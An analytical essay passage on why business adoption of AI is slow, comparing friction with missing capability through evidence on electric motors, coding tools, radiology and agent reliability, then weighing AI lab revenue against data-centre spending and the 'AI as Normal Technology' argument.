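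AI use may be deepening faster than the use of electric motors did. Between 1899 and 1929, the ratio of motors to other sources of factory power rose by 12–21% a year. The ratio of working hours with generative AI to hours without it rose at an annual rate of almost 60%, but that estimate covers only nine months. If it is roughly right, AI would make as much progress in several years as motors made in two decades. If the flat figures for daily use are a better guide, AI could easily take as long as motors did.

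Whether AI adoption is dated from ChatGPT or AlexNet matters less for breadth than for depth. If half of firms use AI by the end of 2028, that will be six years after ChatGPT and sixteen after AlexNet. Even sixteen years is less than half the time motors took to reach half of factory power, although the motor figure measures depth, which is a more demanding standard. On depth, motors reached 5% about sixteen years after their first use in a factory. Generative AI passed that level less than three years after ChatGPT, but thirteen years after AlexNet, which is not much faster than motors.

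When proponents of the objection point to unused machine learning, they usually include methods for forecasting demand or inspecting products that already worked before chatbots existed. Their objection should therefore be judged by adoption since the 2010s or earlier. That adoption began slowly, with only about 3% of American firms knowingly using machine learning in 2017.

The rise since then doesn't show that firms have caught up on those older methods. The St. Louis Fed page dates the jump in paid adoption to after ChatGPT's launch, and writing and searching for information are among the most common uses. A manufacturer that started using a chatbot in 2025 counts as an AI user even if it still forecasts orders in a spreadsheet and inspects every part by eye.

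For generative AI, 2022 is the better starting date because few firms could have used it before then. Improved versions can also reach existing users almost immediately. A factory owner who wanted better motors had to buy and install them, whereas a firm that subscribes to a chatbot usually gets the next model automatically. The firm may still use the new model for the same small share of its work.

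## Why adoption is slow: friction or missing capability

When a firm uses AI for only a small share of its work, AI systems may be able to do much more, but the firm hasn't yet changed its procedures, data and jobs to let them. Economists call such obstacles *friction*. Or the systems may not be good enough at the rest of the work, in which case the firm is right to wait.

Adoption surveys can't show whether friction or missing capability is slowing adoption, because firms give the same answers in either case. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If friction is the main obstacle, better models won't change much by themselves, and adoption will rise gradually as firms reorganise. If the systems lack a necessary ability, adoption could rise abruptly once a laboratory develops it.

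### Spending before the payoff

Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings around them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this kind of delay distorts productivity statistics. A general-purpose technology requires complementary investment, much of it intangible, such as new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. Accountants record the wages for this work as a cost but don't record the result as an asset. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms invest and climbs when the investment pays off, roughly in the shape of a J.

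Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It assigns ten of them to spend two years reorganising the business around AI.

| Year | What the employees do | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the reorganisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All 100 work as usual | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 reorganise, 90 work as usual | $90,000 | $100,000 |
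| 2 | 10 reorganise, 90 produce 5% more | $94,500 | $104,500 |
| 3 | All 100 produce 20% more than in year 0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The last column values each year of reorganisation at $1 million, which is what the ten employees would otherwise have produced. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the firm has wasted nothing. In the third year it rises by 27%, but the real improvement is 15%.

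Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if the intangible investment that went with computers and software were counted. They inferred the size of these intangible assets partly from firms' stock-market values, so the estimate depends on investors having priced them correctly.

Some evidence also comes from AI itself. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. Older businesses suffered most. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison includes only firms that survived, which is a major limitation.

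The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI for poor early returns, but it doesn't show that better returns are coming. A firm that wastes its money on AI has the same early dip in productivity as one that invests wisely. Only a later rise distinguishes them, and most firms using generative AI haven't had it long enough for one to appear.

When asked about obstacles, managers mostly describe friction. In a survey of over 500 technical leaders for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), 46% named connecting agents to existing systems, 42% data quality and 39% change management. Executives interviewed by Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, described gains for individuals that didn't add up to gains for the company, and one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of the results. Peck reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares also lists organisations'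 "natural resistance to change" among the obstacles to its growth. Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming its customers' habits rather than its product, but it may still be right.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on these obstacles. It draws on 66 interviews that three Anthropic economists conducted at 58 companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

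The economists classified about 300 uses of AI. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, 55% let the company do more or better work, while 19% had produced no tangible benefit so far. In 6% of cases another stage of the work held back the result, in 5% checking the output used up the time saved, and in 8% the effect was unclear.

The obstacles came up in the interviews as follows.

| Obstacle | Mentions |
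| --- | --- |
| Volume of AI output that people have to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Inc. Russia concludes too quickly from these counts that weak AI was not the main problem. The need to check output is partly a defect of the technology. People don't recalculate every sum in a spreadsheet by hand, but they check AI output because it is sometimes wrong in ways they can't predict. A more reliable system would need less checking. So two of the three most common complaints could reflect either friction or missing capability.

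Some of the checking is clearly friction. One company expected AI to let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring of claims processors, but its staff kept spending more than ten minutes on some claims that needed only two, Inc. Russia reports. Fear for their jobs was probably part of the reason. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that building a good automated system requires help from experts, who are reluctant to build their own replacement. Staff at another company resisted so strongly that managers withdrew an agent already in use.

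The sample is biased towards finding friction, though. All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out, companies that tried Claude and gave it up are missing. Those companies are the most likely to have found that AI couldn't do the work. The count for regulation may be low for a similar reason, if firms in heavily regulated fields never attempt uses that a regulator would object to.

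The link between reorganisation and value is also hard to interpret. Reorganising may have made those uses valuable, as the J-curve implies. But managers are unlikely to redesign jobs around a tool that did badly in a trial, so they may have reorganised only where AI already worked.

### More code, few more releases

Programming is the best place to look for friction, since AI is unusually good at programming and programmers have adopted it quickly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combines their activity with records of their AI use. It compares developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't.

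Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

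Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links in the release process. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is very low, since zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

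To see how strong this limit is, suppose output depends equally on AI work *A* and human work *H*, both starting at 1. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if *A* rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with an elasticity this low, further speedups in code-writing alone soon add almost nothing to output.

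Even the additional releases may not have been worth much to users. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Users have limited time for apps, so that part of the shortfall may have little to do with organisations or AI.

Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar limit in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), which compares 807 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that didn't. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as before. The gain was gone after two months, but the code stayed about 40% more complex and had about 30% more warnings from automatic checkers. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* attributes much of the later slowdown to these problems and names quality control as a major bottleneck. Some open-source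 projects also report a growing number of low-quality AI submissions from outside contributors, which take up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American.

Resistance to change doesn't seem to be the main reason for such bottlenecks, because they would then be mild at an AI company, and they aren't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Output per person rose, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

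Anthropic's staff know the technology well and are strongly encouraged to use it. If they still have to supervise it constantly, ordinary friction isn't the whole explanation for slow adoption. When Anthropic surveyed its employees in August 2025, most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check or low-stakes. Newer models have probably raised that share, but the waiting agents suggest that much of the work still needs a person's judgement.

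### An employee who can learn

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast where Karpathy predicted gradual diffusion, makes the best-known argument for missing capability. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he argues that large companies haven't transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get normal human labour out of them, and that stodgy management has little to do with it.

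Patel argues that the missing capability is learning on the job. A new employee is often of little use for the first few months and becomes valuable by picking up how the company works, noticing mistakes and improving with practice. A language model starts each session with the abilities it had when its training ended. The user can write longer instructions but can't coach it as a manager coaches a person. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student play until the first mistake, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student. He spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found them passable at many tasks but unable to improve.

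In a December 2025 essay, Patel argues that firms would adopt a system with this ability much faster than they hire people. It could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and every copy could share what one copy had learned. The employer would also avoid much of the risk of hiring a stranger, because it could order another copy of a worker that had already done well. Companies hire people all the time without these advantages, so Patel concludes that slow diffusion wouldn't hold back AI systems that could do an employee's job.

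It is hard to believe that firms would leave a cheap, complete substitute for an office worker unused for decades, and to that extent Patel's argument is convincing. But hardly anyone who blames friction thinks such a substitute exists. They think existing systems could do far more in firms that reorganised around them, and Patel's argument doesn't rule that out.

It also makes hiring sound easier than it is. Companies took decades to move office work to well-qualified people in countries with much lower wages. They first had to write down procedures, arrange supervision and decide who could see which data. An AI employee would learn faster than a contractor abroad, but a bank would still want to know who is responsible when the AI sends a payment to the wrong account.

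Patel is more optimistic about the longer term. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any kind of office work, and he expected very rapid change after that. Developers have since given agents ways to keep notes between sessions, which help, but the notes are more like the instructions given to the next saxophone student than like practice.

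### Unreliable work and costly mistakes

A system can be capable of a task and still fail at it too often. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he says that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between where agents work well and where they don't. He had found AI tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop online, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase costs money.

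Suppose an agent saves a firm $5 on every invoice it processes and gets 99% of them right. If a mistake costs $50 to fix, mistakes cost $0.50 per invoice on average, and the firm gains $4.50. If a mistake costs $1,000 because the money goes to a fraudster, the average cost is $10 per invoice, and the firm loses $5. The firm could pay a clerk $3 to check each invoice. If the clerk catches every error, using the agent still saves the firm $2 per invoice, less than half of the original $5.

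Now suppose a better model gets 99.9% of invoices right. Its mistakes cost an average of $1 per invoice, so the firm gains $4 per invoice without the clerk and stops checking. The firm's gain doubles, although the model's benchmark score rises by less than one point. Adoption could therefore rise suddenly in work with costly errors even if reliability improves smoothly.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Agents catch some of their own errors, so the true figure may be higher. In Anthropic's usage data from November 2025, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person several hours than on short ones, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. Anthropic therefore cut an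 estimate of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth over a decade from 1.8% a year to between 1% and 1.2%, to allow for checking, error handling and rework.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues in Narayanan's group at Princeton measured the reliability of 14 models. They tested, for example, whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it fails when someone rewords the instructions. Recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Firms can now buy newer models than those tested, so the result is better evidence about why adoption was slow up to early 2026 than about the next few years.

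Unreliable agents also create a legal problem. Banks worry about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Clearer liability rules would help, and so would agents that didn't make these mistakes.

### Tasks too small to automate

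Firms may also choose not to adopt AI because it costs more than it saves, even when it works perfectly. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues, estimated the cost of building and running a computer-vision system accurate enough to do each of a range of visual tasks, such as inspecting a product. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that American firms paid for visual tasks.

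Their example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A perfect automatic inspector would save about $14,000 a year. A custom system would have cost far more, because the bakery would have had to pay for engineers, training images and maintenance. A large manufacturer could spread the same costs over many more workers.

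Svanberg and colleagues estimated that even if costs halved every year, half of the vision tasks would not be worth automating until 2026, and people would still be cheaper for some of them in 2042. Firms were right not to buy because of the cost, rather than out of stubbornness or a lack of technical ability. Surveys would still have counted them among the businesses that had failed to absorb machine learning.

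The costs of some parts of the work have since fallen much faster than that. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Many general models can also judge photographs without special training, which removes much of the cost of building a custom system. The bakery could now have a model inspect its ingredients for very little money.

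The bakery might still gain nothing. The time saved adds up to 0.3 of a job, but each of the five bakers saves less than half an hour a day, so the bakery can't employ fewer of them unless it rearranges their work. It also needs cameras in the right places and someone to respond to the system's alerts. Cheaper models don't reduce these costs. In that respect, the obstacle has moved from the price of the technology to the organisation of the work.

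### Radiology after ten years

Radiology has been a test of these arguments since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Reading scans looked like an ideal task for AI because the images are digital and hospitals have millions of past cases for a system to learn from.

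Deena Mousa's article *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, about three-quarters of all cleared medical AI devices. Approval was quick partly because most products do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. A hospital would need dozens of them to cover even the common conditions.

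Radiologists use these tools for only some of their work. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI in their practice, up from 20% in 2018. Use is limited partly for technical reasons. Mousa cites evidence that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data, because the scanners and patients differ. Other reasons are institutional, since insurers have been reluctant to pay for diagnoses made without a doctor or to cover the resulting malpractice claims.

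Doctors don't always make good use of accurate software either. In an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the participating radiologists. Yet showing the radiologists its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen.

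Demand for radiologists has risen. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. One reason is that they spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, according to a study Mousa cites, and much of the rest talking to patients and other doctors. Another is that ageing populations need more scans, and doctors order more when scans become quicker and cheaper. Demand could keep rising even if every radiologist used AI all day, so its rise is weak evidence that AI has failed.

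In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial there, with more than 100,000 women, used AI to sort the scans by risk so that only the riskiest had two readers. Readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a hospital that installed the same software would have no second reading to eliminate. Most of the difference in labour saved would come from how the two countries organise screening.

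American breast screening also has an example of a technology that was widely adopted before it was capable enough. Regulators approved an early kind of computer-aided detection in 1998, Medicare (public health insurance for older people) paid extra for its use, and by 2008 it was used in about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Yet a large 2007 study found that clinics using it sent about 20% more women for biopsies without finding significantly more cancers. Having someone else pay quickly reduced the friction, even though the technology didn't work well.

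### Observations that would separate the diagnoses

A new model's release is close to a natural experiment, because the model improves overnight while the firm stays the same. If people quickly use the new model for harder work, the old model's limits were holding them back. People at Anthropic do this, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The rise in commits from one generation of coding tools to the next also fits this, although software releases lagged far behind.

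One way to test for friction is to compare firms that use the same model. If habits and old procedures are the main obstacle, firms that have used AI from the start should get much more out of it than established ones. Qubit reports that six AI startups that Anthropic interviewed estimated they would need, on average, four times as many employees without AI. Few established firms claim anything comparable. But these are six founders' guesses, and startups tend to choose work that AI does well.

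The use of outside contractors is more informative. Nine of the 58 companies had cut back on them, including one that dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Companies had already had to describe this work precisely and separate it from their other work in order to outsource it. They adopted AI quickly where they had done this organisational work, which is good evidence that friction slows adoption elsewhere. This also fits Patel's argument to some extent, because well-described tasks need the least learning on the job.

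In their Asterisk exchange, Cotra and Narayanan looked for results that would change their minds. Narayanan said that an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected costs to fall. Evidence that skills learned in games or simulations carry over to messy real tasks would also count against his view that AI has to learn inside real organisations. When Cotra asked about AI companies giving their systems a team leader's authority or control over large sums of money, he agreed that this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's agents now work far more hours than its people, but they spend most of a session waiting for a person, so they don't yet meet that test.

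The most useful data we lack would record both models' error rates and the time people spend checking their output. If firms check less as models become more reliable, much of what looks like friction today was a sensible response to bad output. If errors become rare and staff still spend ten minutes on a claim that should take two, the organisation is causing the delay.

The evidence for friction is clearest in writing, searching and processing documents, where AI systems already work well but most firms use them only lightly. Missing capability matters more where mistakes are expensive or the job depends on months of accumulated knowledge. But friction partly results from missing capability. An experienced new hire usually adapts to a firm's existing procedures. AI can't yet do this, which is part of the reason firms have to reorganise around it. Each improvement in reliability or learning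 should therefore also reduce the complementary investment that later adopters need.

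## Whether slow adoption slows innovation

AI laboratories need money and some way to find out what their current models get wrong. Customers supply both, so slow adoption could hold innovation back by limiting either one. Laboratories can still build a better model before businesses have reorganised around the last one.

### Revenue and the cost of data centres

JPMorgan produced the best-known estimate of how much AI must earn to repay investment in data centres. Aliaga (2026), in *How is AI being monetized?*, puts it at $650 billion a year for a 10% return, and calls this a high bar that assumes sustained, broad adoption. The estimate covers the investment JPMorgan expected through 2030, and the revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity", according to the original report quoted by Tom's Hardware. By June 2026, JPMorgan had raised its forecast of AI capital spending through 2030 from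 $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). At the same ratio, the required revenue would be about $700 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have reached about a fifth of the $650 billion, measured by run rate, an unaudited figure that projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in November (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of that month, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times (2026, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*). Reuters could not immediately verify the OpenAI figure (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). In September, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) had put OpenAI near $70 billion, but that number apparently included partners' gross revenue, according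 to a weak source (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *From Bad To Worse*).

Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure because it counts sales that have already happened. In the table, OpenAI's figures come from press reports, via Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), and Anthropic's come from its filing, via Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Anthropic's first two quarters are estimates based on its half-year total and the growth rate in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

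| Revenue in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic | About $4.8 billion | About $11.5 billion | $17 billion |
| Together | About $10.5 billion | About $18.2 billion | $27 billion |

The totals are approximate because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Even so, investment clearly exceeds revenue. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly eight times the two AI companies' combined revenue.

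The industry's total sales are closer to $650 billion than these two companies' sales are, because others, including Google and Microsoft, also sell AI. But adding the cloud companies' sales to the total would count some money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing, the customer has still spent only $100 on AI.

Growth could close the gap quickly. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It has since risen by about 25% in roughly three months, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. At that pace, the two companies alone would reach $650 billion in under two years, while at 50% a year they would take about four.

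### How revenue outruns adoption

Revenue can grow this fast even though only a quarter of American firms use AI, mostly for a small share of their work, because revenue depends on how much each firm spends, and the Census Bureau counts only how many firms use AI.

Suppose that, in a group of 100 firms, 75 spend nothing on AI, 20 each pay $1,000 a year for chatbot subscriptions, and five each pay $100,000 a year for coding agents, for a total of $520,000. If the five heavy users double their spending, AI vendors' revenue rises by 96% and adoption stays at 25%. If 25 more firms buy chatbot subscriptions instead, adoption doubles to 50% but revenue rises by only 5%.

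The $650 billion could therefore come from many light users or from far fewer heavy ones. Large firms already spend roughly $1,000–3,500 per employee each year on software, Aliaga reports. If firms spent another $3,500 per employee on AI, reaching $650 billion would take 186 million employees, more than the whole American workforce. The median OpenAI researcher spends $600 a day on agents, or about $150,000 in a working year. At that rate, 4.3 million people would be enough. Few jobs could justify spending that much today, but revenue could reach the target long before most firms use AI heavily.

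Some of the revenue comes from the AI industry itself. Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its terms of service supplied 5–7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers.

Heavy users can also change their minds quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% to 47%. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months. People familiar with the matter largely blame the flat sales on the cool reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's experience suggests that revenue depends on the quality of the latest model as well as on how many firms have adopted AI. A company with disappointing sales therefore has a reason to spend more on research, if it still has the money.

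### How long investors can carry the gap

Until recently, the four big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of current earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on capital investment, but in the same months of 2026 the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, and the big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

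In October 2025 Goldman Sachs dismissed concerns about the amount of AI investment, arguing that it was below 1% of US output, compared with 2–5% in earlier technology booms (Fortune, 2025). The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, which is more than 2% of US output. Some of that money goes abroad or to projects unrelated to AI, but the boom no longer looks small by historical standards.

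The companies can borrow to cover a shortfall for some time. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects the big data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which is about 60% more than planned for 2026 and about $163 billion more than they take in. If spending then kept rising by 60% a year, and operating cash by 24% a year, its growth rate in the first nine months of 2026, the shortfall would be about $600 billion in 2028 and $1.4 trillion in 2029. Lenders are unlikely to cover gaps that large unless they see AI revenue catching up.

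The AI companies have enough cash for a few years. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. At that rate the money would last three years. But OpenAI has also committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly from 2027 through 2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current run rate.

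Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI. It nearly broke even in the third quarter, with an operating margin of minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It has $900.9 billion of commitments, but some run until 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than its current run rate. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. It could probably survive a year or two of slow sales without abandoning its plans, whereas OpenAI would have to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts.

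### What a fall in investment would do

If spending merely levelled off while chips and methods kept improving, AI's growth rate would fall by about half, on the assumptions used earlier for ten-year projections. If investment recovered after two years, AI would be one year behind its old trend. With a four-month doubling time, a year is three doublings, so the time horizon in 2036 would be an eighth of what it would otherwise have been.

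A crash in AI investment would do more damage than slow adoption alone. In its report, JPMorgan calls a repeat of the telecoms boom its "biggest fear". In that boom, revenue from new fibre networks arrived too slowly to justify continued investment. Much of the fibre stayed useful for decades after its owners went bankrupt, but AI chips lose most of their value within several years, so a long slump would leave laboratories with ageing equipment.

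If customers bought less, research might not fall as much as investment, because companies could use the idle chips for experiments. But they might instead cut experiments first, since research brings in no immediate revenue. Their choice would depend on how much debt they had and whether investors still expected a large market later.

Slow adoption would slow innovation mainly by limiting funding, but only after a long delay. Investors have already financed much of the equipment that laboratories will use in 2027 and 2028, so a shortage of customers would have its main effect from about 2028 onwards, well within the ten-year forecast. Even before any crash, a shortage of customers makes acceleration harder, because part of the recent speed-up came from spending that grew faster each year. If revenue growth continues to slow, AI's contribution to its own research will have to make up the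 difference for innovation to accelerate.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The other link between adoption and innovation is learning from use. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for it in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the economy profoundly over several decades. They contrast this with the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, so that experience with earlier technologies no longer applies.

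They argue that a different constraint slows each stage between the laboratory and widespread use. Researchers crowd into the same fashionable ideas, products have to become reliable, users need time to learn, and firms and legislatures change slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

Slow adoption slows research by limiting the feedback developers get from real use. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". *Lab vs. Life*, an essay examining this argument, compares two AI systems. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human player after three hours of playing against itself. The result of each game was immediately clear from the rules, and losing did no harm. Developers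 of self-driving cars had to put them on real roads, collect data, improve the software and then try harder conditions. This process took two decades because each round required driving safely among people who had not agreed to an experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. Their essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of what an experienced employee knows is not written down, and companies keep other knowledge secret. Discovering something new about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies won't let those speed up indefinitely.

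Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that raw intelligence has limited uses. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect people to spend more of their working time specifying tasks and supervising AI, partly because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Many of the limits on AI's power would then come from outside the system, through permissions, monitoring and law, so a cleverer design wouldn't remove them.

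The essay's main claim is that AI's effects will be slow, though people often cite it as a prediction that AI research will stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. If that is right, slow adoption is weak evidence about the pace of AI innovation. Only the narrower claim about learning from use supports the objection.

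### Replies to the argument from learning

Adoption surveys measure the share of firms that use a system, but how much its developer learns depends on how many tasks people give it. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks. A chatbot that handles a million tasks a day will produce it about ten times a day, so its developer can find the fault even if three-quarters of firms have never used AI. With ten times as many users, the fault would appear about a hundred times a day, but the extra examples would help much less than the first ten. The range of settings in which a system is used matters more than the number of users, because if a fault appears only in hospitals and no hospital uses the system, the developer may never see it.

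AI labs can sometimes gain access to a real-world setting without waiting for a whole industry to adopt their technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sent engineers to work with the tractor-maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for spraying pesticide. Working with one company may give a lab enough experience to fix the obvious problems, although that company's fields and staff will differ from those of others.

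The strongest reply to the claim that slow adoption slows innovation is that AI laboratories are among the first to use their own models. When a model makes a mistake in a training program at Anthropic, people in the same company can correct the model. They can then try a new version on the same task, often with a computer checking the result, without permission from a hospital or an insurer. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, up from just over 80% in May. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but these figures show that the company can test its models on serious work without outside help.

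In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the company's core business plan and warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company with that plan will give its own researchers computing power even while most other industries are still running trials of machine learning.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This argument is convincing for deployment. But building them is limited by chips, electricity, money and slow experiments, and a bank's reluctance to change its procedures affects these only through its spending on AI. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start to improve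 themselves.

They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to that point. AI systems have since taken on much more of the work at leading laboratories, but the estimates described earlier suggest the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Wider adoption would fund more computing power but would hardly affect how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Other critics dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas factories had to adapt to electric motors. A few companies or countries might also adopt AI early and outcompete the cautious ones. Skills that AI learns in programming might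 carry over to other fields, so it would need much less practice in each.

We don't yet know how far such skills carry over. If they carry over well, slow adoption will barely slow AI's progress. Otherwise, it will make AI innovation uneven, with little progress at work that laboratories can't reproduce, and a forecast about AI in general will be only partly right.

### Fast innovation and slow economic change

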